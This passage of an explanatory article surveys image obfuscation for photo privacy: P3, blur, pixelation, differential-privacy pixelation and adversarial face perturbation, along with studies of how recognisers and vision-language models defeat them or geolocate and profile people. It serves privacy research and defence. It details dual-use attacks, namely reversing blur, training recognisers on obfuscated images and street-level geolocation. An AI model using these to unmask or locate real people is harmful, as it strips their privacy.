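# Learned image obfuscation: hiding photographs from machine recognition while people can still recover them

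## Hiding a photograph from machines but not from people

Learned image obfuscation techniques alter a photograph so that automated recognition fails on it while people can still see, or recover, what it shows. Blurring and pixelation follow a fixed rule, whereas learned obfuscation uses a neural network, trained on many example pictures, to work out the alteration for each new one. A *recogniser* is any model that extracts content from an image, such as a classifier, a face matcher, or a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in words. The *obfuscator* turns the original photograph into a *protected image*, and a *deobfuscator* restores the original for someone entitled to it, usually with a secret *key*.

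According to Google's *Set up & manage your face groups*, when face grouping is on, Google Photos finds the faces in each picture, computes numerical models of them, estimates which ones belong to the same person and groups their pictures. If a face isn't visible, the service may use clothing and the time between shots. By default, only the account holder can see the groups, and turning the feature off deletes the face models.

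Google's Gemini models now work on the same library. Google tells users in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that it may guess the ages and locations of the people who appear most often, and infer "insights related to your life". In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, describes needing the family van's number plate at a tyre shop, which Gemini read from a stored photograph. Gemini had also suggested all-weather tyres after finding photographs of the family's road trips. The connection that lets Gemini use the library in this way is off by default.

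The parent may like all of this, or may want Google to store the pictures without analyzing them. They may also worry less about Google than about whoever copies the pictures next, such as someone who breaks into the account or a company that scrapes shared albums.

### Who sees what

| Party | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The original, the protected image, the key if there is one | Control over the platform's software |
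| Authorised viewer | The protected image, and the key if the picture needs restoring | The original, until restoration |
| Recogniser | The protected image, often alongside unprotected pictures of the same people | The key |
| Restoration attacker | The protected image, public photographs, sometimes a copy of the obfuscator | The key |

A restoration attacker tries to undo the obfuscation without the key, usually by training a network. Assumptions about what this attacker knows vary widely between designs. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a face-protection system called ARFP and assumes an attacker who can collect protected and ordinary faces from the web, but who has neither the user's key nor the obfuscator's internal parameters. Cryptographers usually assume that everything about a system is public except the key. This stronger assumption is the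 realistic one for a photo app, because anyone who can install the app can run a hundred thousand public photographs through it, keep each original with its protected version, and train a network to recover the originals. If the photographs are labelled with names, the attacker can also use the pairs to train a recogniser that identifies people in protected images without restoring them.

Obfuscation does not control what authorised viewers do with a photograph. *Privacy Intelligence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of photo privacy on social networks, describes the case of Alice, who posts holiday pictures of herself and her partner Bob for "people who know me". Bob may not want Alice's friends to learn of the relationship, and one of those friends may pass the pictures on. Requiring a key to recover the pictures would prevent neither problem, because Alice's friends would have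 the key. The table has no row for people who appear in a picture without owning it, because almost no design gives them a say.

### What current models read in an ordinary photograph

Liu and colleagues separate what a viewer can see directly in a picture, such as a face or a street sign, from what can only be inferred. Vision-language models have made such inference easier. *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, a 2026 paper on judging the severity of these privacy leaks, lists demographics, location, socioeconomic status and lifestyle among the traits that the models infer from innocuous-looking images. Earlier models could do this too. In *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which models inferred attributes such as occupation, location and interests with up to 77.6% accuracy, even when the picture had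 no person in it.

In *More than Meets the Eye*, Akcay, Rao and colleagues combined one human observer's reading of a snapshot of a skateboarder with that of commercial AI tools. They inferred an age range of 17 to 22, a date in the late 2000s from the clothes, probable tastes in music, and New York as the most likely city. The New York guess relied on knowing who the photographer was, so the example illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it.

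The best measurements are for location. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two inexpensive models on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and visible metadata. The models listed the clues in each picture, then used web search to narrow the location from country to street. With this staged procedure, Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the pictures within 1 km and 58.48% within 25 km, with a median error of 9.24 km. GPT-5-mini placed 7.62% within 1 km when simply asked for the location, 11.05% when it could also search the web, and 16.95% with the staged procedure. Each attempt at a picture cost less than 20 US cents.

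One example shows a shopping street. The model detected two shopfronts, a faint third sign in the distance, black streetlights and red kerbs. It narrowed the location from the United States to Texas to Austin, then to the one development where those shops stand together, and proposed that the photo was taken from an upper floor of a particular apartment building. Signs appeared in 69.2% of the pictures that Gemini-3-Flash located to within 1 km, so photographs with "no direct location indicators" could still contain a good deal of writing, as most people's photographs do.

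Newer models do comparably well with no special procedure. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,536 Flickr photographs. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.34% within 1 km of where they were taken, and GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.17%. Specialised geolocation systems had scored higher on this test, partly because they matched pictures to others by the same photographer in their reference collections. Once Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers, the best specialised system fell to 12.13%, below both general-purpose models. The general-purpose models may have been trained on old public Flickr pictures, which would raise their scores somewhat, but even so, a stalker no longer needs a specialised tool.

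Linking pictures to a person is a separate skill. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) invented forty people, spread their faces, documents, addresses and travel details over separate images and texts, and asked more than fifty vision-language models to connect them. They report that 60% of the widely used models could do this, with accuracy of up to 80%. The people are fictitious, so no model could have memorized them. Refusals counted as failures, so the scores depend on how often a model refuses as well as on its ability to make the links.

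A whole album reveals more than its individual pictures. For *PAL-Bench*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated albums for fifty synthetic people, averaging 733 pictures each, and gave AI systems the captions, legible text, times, approximate locations and face groupings that ordinary software had extracted from them. The systems had to work out facts about the owner, such as job, city and habits, and identify the recurring people. The best system recovered about 61% of the owner facts. Without the face data, its score for identifying people fell to zero, but it still recovered 62% of the owner facts. Removing the text lowered its score on owner facts by 26.5 percentage points. Legible text appears in 82.4% of the pictures in these albums, compared with a median of 17% in the real albums of ten volunteers, so a real family's album would probably reveal less. Even so, a tool that defeats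 only face matching leaves much of the owner's biography recoverable.

### Two meanings of "recoverable"

A protected photograph can be recoverable for people in two quite different ways, and papers do not always say which they mean.

An altered photograph may stay *readable as it stands*. If a parent shares an album of their children, the parent's sister can see them without a key or extra software, while a face matcher misidentifies them. The alteration has to be slight for this to work, and any stranger who gets into the album can see the children too.

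A hidden photograph can also be *restorable with a key*. Strangers and the platform see scrambled pixels or somebody else's face, while the intended viewer's device runs the deobfuscator before showing the picture. This keeps out people as well as machines, but every viewing device needs the software and a key, and the file must survive whatever compression the platform applies. Some systems, such as ARFP, instead publish a portrait that people can still recognise and let a key holder remove the alteration.

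Ordinary encryption already lets anyone with the key restore a photograph exactly, and its security is far better understood, but it can make photographs harder to view on the web and share. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* describes an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, under which only the user's trusted devices hold the keys to most of the account's data, including photographs. Turning it on disables web access, according to Apple's *How to turn on Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, though the owner can allow web access again and approve each temporary session from a trusted device. Shared Albums and links that anyone can open do not support the setting. Apple says it stores photographs in Shared Albums under its standard protection, in which it holds keys, because these albums can be made public on the web.

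Encryption may be enough for a family who all use Apple devices, since their shared photo library can stay encrypted if every member has the setting on. But a server that holds only ciphertext cannot make thumbnails for browsing, crop or brighten a picture, or show it to someone who has no key. Many platforms also accept only image files, and recompress them. *Balancing image privacy and usability with thumbnail preserving encryption* (Tajik, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a compromise in which the encrypted file is itself an image with the same thumbnail as the original. An owner who remembers the picture can find it in a grid of coarse previews and then decrypt it. The platform can also run its recognisers on the thumbnail, which raises the question, also relevant to blurring, of how much they can extract from so little detail.

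### How recognition works, and how small changes upset it

A classifier takes the numbers that make up an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog", "beach" or "birthday cake". Its prediction is the label with the highest score. It learns from labelled examples which patterns should raise which score.

Face matching needs a different method because nobody can list every person in advance. The network turns each face into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and training pushes embeddings of the same person together and those of different people apart. To compare two faces, the software measures the angle between their embeddings. The cosine of that angle, called the cosine similarity, is near 1 when the embeddings point in almost the same direction, and the software declares a match when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Google describes its "face models"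 as something of this sort. To recognize a new person, the software needs only one named reference photograph, and the network doesn't have to be retrained.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image's pixels, computed to make a recogniser err. Small changes can do this because there are so many pixels. A linear recogniser, for example, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by two grey levels, upwards where the weight is negative and downwards where it is positive, the total falls by twice the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 such values, and although no single shift is noticeable, they all lower the total. Real networks are not linear, but for small changes they behave enough like this for the method to work. It computes the gradient, which is how the output responds to each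 pixel, takes a small step against it, and repeats. For a face matcher, the aim is to turn the embedding of the protected face away from that of the original.

Computing the gradient requires the recogniser's internals. An attacker who has them is working in the *white-box* setting. (These terms come from security research, where the perturbation is an attack; in photo privacy, the "attacker" is the owner protecting a picture.) The parent doesn't have the internals of Google's face matcher, so this is the *black-box* setting. The usual workaround is to compute the perturbation against several public face matchers and hope that it also works on the unknown one. The extent to which it does is called *transferability*, and it depends on different networks having learned similar features. A platform can also change its network at any time, and pictures already published will still carry the old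 perturbation.

Vision-language models make a photograph harder to hide. They convert the image into many vectors and pass these to a language model, which may use a shop sign, vegetation or a kerb as well as a face. Shi and colleagues chose to redraw such clues instead of perturbing pixels, partly because redrawing depends less on whether an edit made against one model also works on others.

### The training objective

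Most of the designs fit one template. Write *x* for the original, *k* for the key, *z* for the protected image that the obfuscator makes from them, and *x̂* for what the deobfuscator gets back from *z* and *k*. Training then seeks the smallest value of

L = a · L_recognition + b · L_restoration + c · L_visibility

L_recognition is high when the recogniser still succeeds on *z*; for faces it can be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of *z* and *x*. L_restoration is the difference between *x̂* and *x*, and L_visibility is the difference between *z* and *x*. The designer picks the weights a, b and c. At each step the software protects a batch of photographs, runs the recogniser and the deobfuscator on the results, adds up the terms, and adjusts the obfuscator and deobfuscator slightly to lower the total, without changing the recogniser. The weights also determine which kind of recovery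 a system offers. If b is zero, the picture stays readable but nobody can restore it. The protected image may look like anything when c is zero, so recovering the photograph depends entirely on the key.

The terms conflict for reasons that more training will not remove. If c is large, *z* has to look almost exactly like *x*, so the obfuscator can only exploit features that the known recognisers use and people ignore. These are the features that another recogniser, or one retrained on protected images, is least certain to use.

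Accurate restoration causes a different problem. If *z* and *k* together are enough to rebuild the original, *z* must contain whatever information *k* does not supply, and the restoration attacker can look for it there too. A network may also learn to ignore the key, since none of the three terms penalizes restoration with a wrong key. And if *z* must both resemble the original and carry the data needed for restoration, that data has to be stored in faint pixel differences, which JPEG compression discards. An invertible network, whose input can be computed exactly from its complete output, avoids some of these problems in theory, but the complete output includes more than the protected image.

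The training objective in ARFP, by Zhang and colleagues, departs from the template. Besides terms for authorised restoration and identity, it includes one for reading back a number hidden in the image to reveal tampering, and it subtracts a term for the error of a restoration attacker that trains alongside the obfuscator. No term penalises visible change. Instead, the software multiplies the perturbation by a fixed strength factor α before adding it to the photograph.

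### Measuring closeness and protection

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, turns pixel error into decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Higher is closer, and each halving of the error adds about 6 dB. Take a result of 31.2 dB. Dividing by 20 gives 1.56, ten to the power 1.56 is about 36.3, and 255 divided by 36.3 is about 7. The two images differ by roughly 7 grey levels in the root-mean-square sense.

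Readers cannot tell from that figure where the error is. An error of seven levels in every pixel looks like faint grain or a slight change in brightness. An error of 70 levels in 1% of the pixels and none in the rest has the same RMSE, but in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that 1% can be a square of 100 by 100, enough to cover a face in a group photograph. Papers also use PSNR both to measure how visibly the protected image differs from the original and to measure how closely the restored image matches the original. A system that scrambles pictures and restores them well should have a low PSNR for the protected image and a high PSNR for the restored one.

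SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For windows *x* and *y* with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_xy,

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. Brightening a whole picture by 7 levels lowers its PSNR considerably but barely lowers its SSIM, because the edges and textures still line up. Blurring away the texture lowers SSIM sharply.

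How much a method changes a photograph is a poor guide to how well it protects it. Shi and colleagues tested several ways of hiding a photograph's location, all of which leave the picture readable, against GPT-5-mini, which had located 16.95% of the unprotected pictures within 1 km. General editing by an image generator lowered PSNR to 15.78 dB, an error of about 41 grey levels, and the model still located 9.52%. Their own method, GeoShift, rewrites a few chosen details to suggest a false place. Its PSNR was 33.76 dB, and the model located 2.48% of the pictures. GeoShift therefore hid locations better while changing the pictures far less, though viewers see some false details.

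For faces, the usual measure is the protection success rate, which Zhang and colleagues define as 100% minus the recogniser's accuracy on the protected images. It needs to be reported with a figure for unprotected images, since a poor recogniser would miss many of those anyway, and with the names of the recognisers tested. ARFP averaged 95.91% over eight recognisers that the test treated as black boxes, and 87.99% on the most resistant one. At the average rate, about 29 portraits in an album of 700 would still match. A platform that also groups photographs by clothing and time, as Google does, could use those 29 to label some of the photographs grouped with them.

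## P3 and blurring, and the networks that learned to read them

In 2013, Facebook rejected fully encrypted photographs. In *P3*, Ra, Govindan and Ortega (2013) proposed encrypting only the small part of a JPEG file that carries most of the picture. The rest would remain an ordinary image that Facebook would accept and could still resize or crop. They wanted to protect private photographs from strangers who guess a photograph's web address and from platforms that run face recognition on the images they store.

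With P3, the platform and the public see a murky grey picture, and an authorised viewer's device uses a key to rebuild the original. P3 applies a fixed rule and involves no learning. Blurring and pixelation can hide just a face or number plate and leave the rest of the photograph readable, but there is no key to recover the hidden part. Three years after P3, other researchers trained neural networks to recognise what was in P3's murky pictures and in blurred and pixelated ones.

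### How P3 splits a photograph

JPEG compression cuts an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rewrites each block as 64 numbers, called coefficients. The first, the DC coefficient, gives the block's average brightness. The other 63, the AC coefficients, measure how strongly the block varies in particular patterns, from a broad fade to fine stripes. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result, which is where it loses detail. In most photographs, a few large coefficients carry the main shapes, and the rest are small or zero.

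P3 works on the rounded coefficients. The user picks a threshold T, and the software makes two images, one public and one secret:

- It moves every DC coefficient to the secret image and puts 0 in the public one.
- An AC coefficient between −T and T stays in the public image, with 0 in the secret one.
- For an AC coefficient *y* beyond that range, the public image gets T, and the secret image gets the excess, |*y*| − T, with the sign of *y*.

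Here are five made-up coefficients from one block, with T = 20:

| Coefficient | Original | Public image | Secret image | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 310 | 0 | 310 | 0 + 310 = 310 |
| AC | 47 | 20 | 27 | 20 + 27 = 47 |
| AC | −33 | 20 | −13 | 20 − 13 − 40 = −33 |
| AC | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| AC | −8 | −8 | 0 | −8 + 0 = −8 |

In the third row, simple addition would give 7, because the public image holds +20 although the original was negative. The viewer's device therefore also subtracts 2T, here 40, whenever the secret value is negative. An outsider who finds a 20 in the public image can guess that a large coefficient belongs there, but cannot tell 47 from −33. Ra and colleagues emphasize the missing signs, which are close to random. An attacker who wants the smallest average squared error can do no better than to replace each such coefficient with zero.

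The owner's device encrypts the secret image with a key the owner has shared privately. The prototype stored the encrypted image on Dropbox because Facebook and Flickr stripped out extra data hidden inside uploaded pictures. At thresholds of 15 to 20, the secret file was about a fifth of the original's size, and the two files together took 5 to 10% more space than the original. A lower threshold hides more but makes the secret file bigger.

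Recombination still works after the platform resizes or crops the public image. These operations are linear, so shrinking two images and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first. The viewer's device therefore applies the same transformation to the secret image and the correction before adding them to the public image. Facebook and Flickr did not publish their exact settings, so Ra and colleagues searched common ones for a close match. Restored pictures reached 49.2 dB when they knew the transformation, 39.8 dB on Flickr and 34.4 dB on Facebook. The Facebook figure corresponds to an error of about five grey levels, which few viewers would notice.

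### The evidence that P3 stopped recognition

Ra and colleagues tested the privacy of the public image by running standard image-analysis software on it, and recommended thresholds between 10 and 20 based on the results. They did not claim to prove that the image was private, since that would take an accurate theory of what people can see.

The public images had a PSNR of about 10 to 15 dB. That figure hardly changed between thresholds of 10 and 100, even though parts of the original became visible at 100, so it is a poor measure of privacy. At thresholds below 20, a face detector found no faces in a collection of 450 portraits, and an edge detector's output matched the original's on barely 20% of pixels. SIFT, a method that picks out distinctive points so that software can match two pictures, found no points below a threshold of 10. It found more at higher thresholds, but few corresponded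 to points in the original.

Ra and colleagues tested face recognition on a database of 994 people using Eigenface, a 1991 method that describes each face as a mixture of template faces. Its top match was correct for more than 80% of ordinary photographs and less than 20% of P3's public images. At threshold 20, the right person was among its top 50 matches about 45% of the time. They also tried a stronger attack, training Eigenface on public images, and concluded that face recognition was unlikely to succeed against P3.

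Ra and colleagues were too optimistic. With so many people in the database, a random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries, so a success rate near 20% means the public images still contained a good deal of identifying information. Eigenface was also a weak method by 2013. However, Ra and colleagues described P3's privacy as only "pretty good" and advised anyone who needed more to use end-to-end encryption.

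An earlier warning also came from *Recovering Missing Coefficients in DCT-Transformed Images* (2012), which dealt with estimating hidden coefficients, including the DC ones, from the visible ones. The AC coefficients narrow down the DC coefficient because every pixel in the finished block has to lie between black and white. An attacker would use this approach to restore the image, but the attack that did the most damage to P3 did not try to restore it.

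### Training on the protected images

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows the obfuscation method and its settings but has no key. The attacker obfuscates labelled public pictures the same way and trains an ordinary neural network to predict the labels from the obfuscated versions. The resulting *retrained recogniser* predicts a name or a digit for each new protected image without restoring it.

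They tried this on four collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The AT&T collection has ten portraits each of 40 people. FaceScrub, the hardest, supplied 66,033 pictures of 530 celebrities. They trained a separate network for each obfuscation method and tested it on pictures kept out of training. Mosaicing, or pixelation, replaced each square of pixels with its average colour. The table gives the percentage of first guesses that were right.

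| Collection | Chance | Unprotected | P3, T = 20 | P3, T = 10 | P3, T = 1 | Mosaic, 8 × 8 squares | Mosaic, 16 × 16 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.71 | 79.93 | 74.19 | 58.54 | 83.42 | 52.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.57 | 74.56 | 65.98 | 33.21 | 53.95 | 31.81 |
| AT&T | 2.5 | 95.00 | 97.50 | 93.75 | 83.75 | 95.00 | 96.25 |
| FaceScrub | 0.19 | 75.49 | 40.02 | 31.21 | 17.42 | 65.25 | 57.56 |

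With P3 at threshold 20, one of the recommended settings, the network correctly identified almost 80% of digits and 40% of celebrities. The celebrity figure is about 200 times the rate of guessing. At threshold 1, which hides nearly everything P3 can hide, the network still identified 17% of celebrities. The AT&T figures, which look the most alarming, come from only 80 test portraits, so the apparent improvement from 95% to 97.5% under P3 is a difference of two pictures.

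Mosaics protected the faces no better. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the network named 57% of the celebrities correctly and had the right name in its top five guesses 72% of the time. The size of the squares matters less than how many of them cover the face. The FaceScrub portraits were 224 pixels across, which leaves 14 by 14 squares, while the same mosaic reduced each MNIST digit to four squares. Thumbnail-preserving encryption has the same weakness, because its preview is in effect a mosaic of the original. If a face fills enough of the preview, a platform can train a recogniser on it.

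To test blurring, McPherson and colleagues used YouTube's own face-blurring tool, without knowing how it worked. They uploaded videos made from the AT&T portraits and downloaded the blurred versions. A network trained on the blurred frames identified 57.75% of the test frames, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The researchers could not identify any of the faces by eye.

Their copy of P3 differed slightly from the original. By their description, the software replaced every coefficient above the threshold with the threshold value and treated DC coefficients the same way, whereas P3 sets them to zero. Blocks close to mid-grey would then have kept their true average. This can't explain the results, though, because at threshold 1 hardly any of that information would survive, and the network still identified 83.75% of the AT&T faces.

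Hiding the signs of the large coefficients, as P3 does, did little to prevent recognition. An attacker needs the signs to reconstruct a face, but needs far less information to pick one of 530 known people, and the positions of the large coefficients already show where the strong edges are. The attacker doesn't have to work out which patterns identify each person, because the network learns them in training.

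The attacker needs labelled pictures of the candidates, because this network can identify only people who were in its training set. A platform that holds a family's older albums, with names attached to the faces, has such pictures.

A recogniser trained on ordinary photographs may fail on protected ones simply because its training included nothing like them. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how a retrained recogniser would do. A proper test needs a recogniser retrained on protected photographs, and Eigenface shows that it must also be a good one. Later designs, such as the cloud photo storage scheme k-RTIO and systems that replace faces, need the same test.

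### Meta's tests of blur and pixelation

Organisations that publish photographs for training AI still mostly blur the faces. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested how much protection blurring gives, using one attack that restores the picture and another that retrains a recogniser.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. These neighbourhoods overlap, so the blurred picture has as many numbers as the original, and in exact arithmetic only one original fits them. Real software rounds the numbers and takes shortcuts, which makes reversal harder. The *reversal attack* starts with random noise as its guess at the original. It then blurs the guess with the same software, compares the result with the blurred picture, and adjusts the guess to shrink the difference, repeating these steps 5,000 times. To compute the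 adjustments, Mahloujifar and colleagues rewrote the blurring routines of two popular image libraries step by step and treated the rounding as having no effect on the gradient. The attacker needs no training data but must know the software and its settings.

Pixelation defeats this attack because it discards information. Pixelating a pixelated picture again with the same grid changes nothing, so the pixelated picture is itself an exact solution to the attacker's problem, as is every other picture with the same average in each grid cell.

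In the *discrimination attack*, which McPherson and colleagues used, the attacker trains a recogniser on labelled obscured pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues measured both attacks on handwritten digits and house numbers. On licence plates they measured only reversal, because they had too few labelled digits from plates to train a recogniser. They considered identifying real people from obscured faces a violation of their privacy, so for faces they show some reconstructions but give no recognition rates.

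The table shows the percentage of house-number digits read correctly. An ordinary recogniser read 94.49% of them before obfuscation. DP-Pix is pixelation with random noise added. Here "4 × 4" means the whole digit becomes a grid of four by four squares, whereas McPherson and colleagues gave the size of each square in pixels.

| Obfuscation | Ordinary recogniser | Same recogniser after reversal | Retrained recogniser |
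|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, smaller radius | 56.77 | 84.22 | 84 |
| Blur, larger radius | 29.57 | 55.41 | 72 |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 | 25.87 | 25.88 | 55.07 |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 | 19.58 | 19.59 | 23.82 |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 | 21.14 | 25.94 | 49.23 |
| DP-Pix, 2 × 2 | 19.34 | 19.57 | 12.91 |

Although there are ten digits, a recogniser that always guessed the most common one would probably score just under 20%. Blur protected poorly against both attacks. On licence plates, reversing the blur raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88% at the smaller radius and from 26% to 60% at the larger one. For pixelated plates, the share stayed between 22% and 25%. The software scored 22% even on a plate reduced to one flat colour, perhaps because plates follow a fixed format.

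Pixelation at 4 × 4 looks safe in the first two columns but much less safe in the third, where retraining doubled the score. On MNIST, the retrained recogniser read 83.54% of the digits at 4 × 4 and 51.16% at 2 × 2. Nine years earlier, McPherson and colleagues had found 83.42% and 52.13% at the same levels of detail. A few coarse squares seem to hold a fixed amount of information about a digit, and both teams' networks probably extracted most of it.

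An attacker who has the obfuscation software can make the labelled pictures that the discrimination attack needs, and Mahloujifar and colleagues have released their software as a package. They nevertheless consider this attack less realistic, because an attacker may not have labelled pictures with the same obfuscation. Their conclusion that pixelation beats blur is sound. We don't know how well a retrained recogniser would do on faces pixelated this coarsely, because McPherson and colleagues' coarsest faces still had about 6 by 7 squares.

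Coarsely pixelating faces barely reduces a dataset's usefulness for training a classifier, though it would do more harm to a family album. When Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced each face in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with that face's average colour, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the images fell only from 75.85% to 75.36%.

### Noise with a guarantee

Pixelation gives the same output every time for the same picture, which makes it easy to learn. Fan, in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, added random noise in 2018, and with it a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy comes from statistics, where it limits how much a published result can reveal about whether any one person's record was in the data. For pictures, Fan defined two images as neighbours if they have the same dimensions and differ in at most *m* pixels. An obfuscator A is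 then ε-differentially private if, for any neighbours I₁ and I₂ and any output O,

Pr[A(I₁) = O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(I₂) = O]

When ε is small, both originals are almost equally likely to have produced what the attacker sees.

This method, later called DP-Pix, divides a greyscale picture into squares of *b* by *b* pixels and averages the pixels in each square. Changing *m* pixels by at most 255 levels each can shift these averages by at most 255*m*/*b*² in total. To mask a shift of that size, the software adds a random number to each average, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 255*m*/(*b*²ε), which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. It then clips the results to the range 0 to 255.

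With Fan's default values, *b* = 16, *m* = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise shifts each block up or down by about 32 grey levels on average, and no output is more than 1.65 times as likely for one of two neighbouring images as for the other. Without averaging the pixels in each block, the noise would need a scale of 8,160 levels, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

The guarantee covers images that differ in at most sixteen pixels. Fan's examples of sensitive content are larger, at about 120 pixels for the area around the eyes in an AT&T portrait and about 360 for a pedestrian in a street scene. For two portraits that differ in 120 pixels, the same noise gives an ε of 3.75, so a given output may be up to 43 times as likely from one as from the other. Two different people's portraits can differ in all 10,304 pixels, which raises ε above 300, and the guarantee then gives no meaningful protection.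 Setting *m*, the number of pixels covered, to 120 would bring the factor back down to 1.65, but the noise would average 239 levels, nearly the full range from black to white. Zhang, Wang and Ji (2024) object more generally in *SemDP* that DP-Pix protects only pixels, when what needs protecting is the meaning of a face, such as whose it is.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether DP-Pix hides a face. Fan repeated McPherson and colleagues' attack on the AT&T portraits, retraining the network for each noise level. The network identified 96.25% of the portraits after plain pixelation. With DP-Pix, it identified 77.5% at ε = 1, 43.75% at ε = 0.5 and 3.75% at ε = 0.1, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. At ε = 0.1 the noise averages 159 levels, so people would not see much in the images either.

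The value of ε alone does not show how well a face is hidden. In *Differential Privacy for Image Publication* (2019), Fan introduced DP-Blur, which adds noise to squares only 4 pixels wide and then blurs the result. At ε = 0.5, the retrained network identified 7.5% of the faces, far fewer than under DP-Pix with the same ε, because the smaller squares require sixteen times as much noise.

Differential privacy's formal guarantee also holds after any later processing that uses only the output, but such processing can still help an attacker. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, Reilly and Fan tested a method called Snow, which turns randomly chosen pixels grey. With Snow at its weakest setting, iris-recognition software could match 10% of eye pictures. After they smoothed away the grey specks with a standard filter, it matched 77%.

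*LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) applies the guarantee to each pixel. It removes the broad shapes that people rely on, then randomly flips some of the 24 bits that encode each pixel's colour, sparing the most important ones. The default ε is 20 per pixel, which allows an attacker to be almost certain of a pixel's value, since e²⁰ is about 485 million. The bound for a whole image is looser still, as the paper acknowledges. A recogniser trained on these images could tell whether two faces belonged to the same person with 99.75% accuracy, compared with 99.77% for ordinary photographs. At ε = 1, accuracy fell to 52.88%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

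Cao and colleagues designed their system for face recognition on a server that never sees the original photograph, so they want the recogniser to work. They also tested an attacker who tried to match a protected face to an ordinary photograph, and the attacker did only 4.5 percentage points better than guessing. But an attacker who knows the method could apply it to the ordinary photograph, then run the retrained recogniser on both.

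Nobody, authorized or not, can restore the original exactly from a DP-Pix image, so an owner who wants the photograph back has to keep a separate copy. The software does not keep its random numbers. If viewers had them as a key, they could subtract the noise wherever the result had not been cut off at black or white, but they would get back only the averages, one number for every 256 pixels. The guarantee also rules out exact recovery from the output alone, since anyone who could work out the original could tell it from its neighbours. Fan counts this as a drawback when somebody later needs the original, for example as forensic evidence.

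## Perturbed photographs in cloud storage

An owner who stores an album with P3 must decrypt the murky pictures to tell them apart. *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy* (Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues, 2021) proposes two schemes, one learned and one not, meant to let people browse stored photographs as usual while the host's face recogniser fails on them. Both schemes keep photographs recoverable in both senses: anyone, including a stranger, can still see what the protected picture shows, and the owner can restore the original with a secret.

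Rajabi and colleagues assume that the host stores pictures unaltered but runs a recogniser trained on public photographs or users' earlier uploads. They also assume that the host has no other information about the pictures, although Google Photos, for example, may use the time between shots.

### Six requirements

Rajabi and colleagues start from what an ordinary owner could manage, and set six requirements:

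- Black-box: the owner knows nothing about the host's network, including which people it can name, and cannot send it test pictures.
- Recognizability: people can browse the protected images in the host's normal interface without undoing anything first.
- Recoverability: the owner can restore the original with little or no visible loss, but the host cannot remove or weaken the perturbation.
- Low computational cost: an owner with a modest collection of pictures, and no access to the host's training data, can produce the perturbation without excessive computing.
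- Low storage cost: whatever the owner keeps for restoration is small and does not grow with the album.
- Compatibility: the scheme works without the host's help. Google Drive and iCloud, for example, ignored previews embedded in image files, so an owner could not simply encrypt a photograph and attach a small readable copy.

Most earlier methods computed a separate adversarial perturbation for each picture. To undo them all, the owner would have to keep every perturbation, which takes nearly as much space as keeping the originals. To save space, Rajabi and colleagues' learned scheme reuses one perturbation for many pictures, and the other scheme regenerates each picture's perturbation from a short key.

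### UEP: one learned pattern for many faces

Universal Ensemble Perturbation (UEP) is universal because it adds the same pattern to every face. The ensemble is the group of networks used to compute that pattern. UEP targets a recogniser that has finished training, whereas the face-cloaking tool Fawkes is meant to spoil what a recogniser learns.

Rajabi and colleagues picked ten celebrities from FaceScrub, took 150 to 200 pictures of each, and trained three small networks to identify the person in a picture. Two networks took pictures at full resolution and one at about half, because a host might shrink pictures to weaken the perturbation. With fewer than three networks, they found it harder to learn a pattern that transferred to unknown recognisers. Using more than three added computing time but little protection.

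They then took 200 of the training pictures and searched for a single pattern δ that would make all three networks misname at least 70% of them. The search minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · Σ max(Y_true − Y_other, −κ)

where the sum runs over every network and every picture. Y_true is the probability that the network gives to the right name, and Y_other is the highest probability it gives to a wrong one. The first term keeps the pattern faint. The second falls as the wrong name pulls ahead, until its lead reaches κ. (The published formula has the two probabilities the other way round, which would reward correct recognition, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) A large c produces a strong, visible pattern, and a very small c may produce none that works. The software tries different values of c and keeps the faintest pattern that passes the 70% test.

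UEP does not add the pattern directly to the pixels. With pixel values *x* scaled to run from 0 to 1, the protected value is

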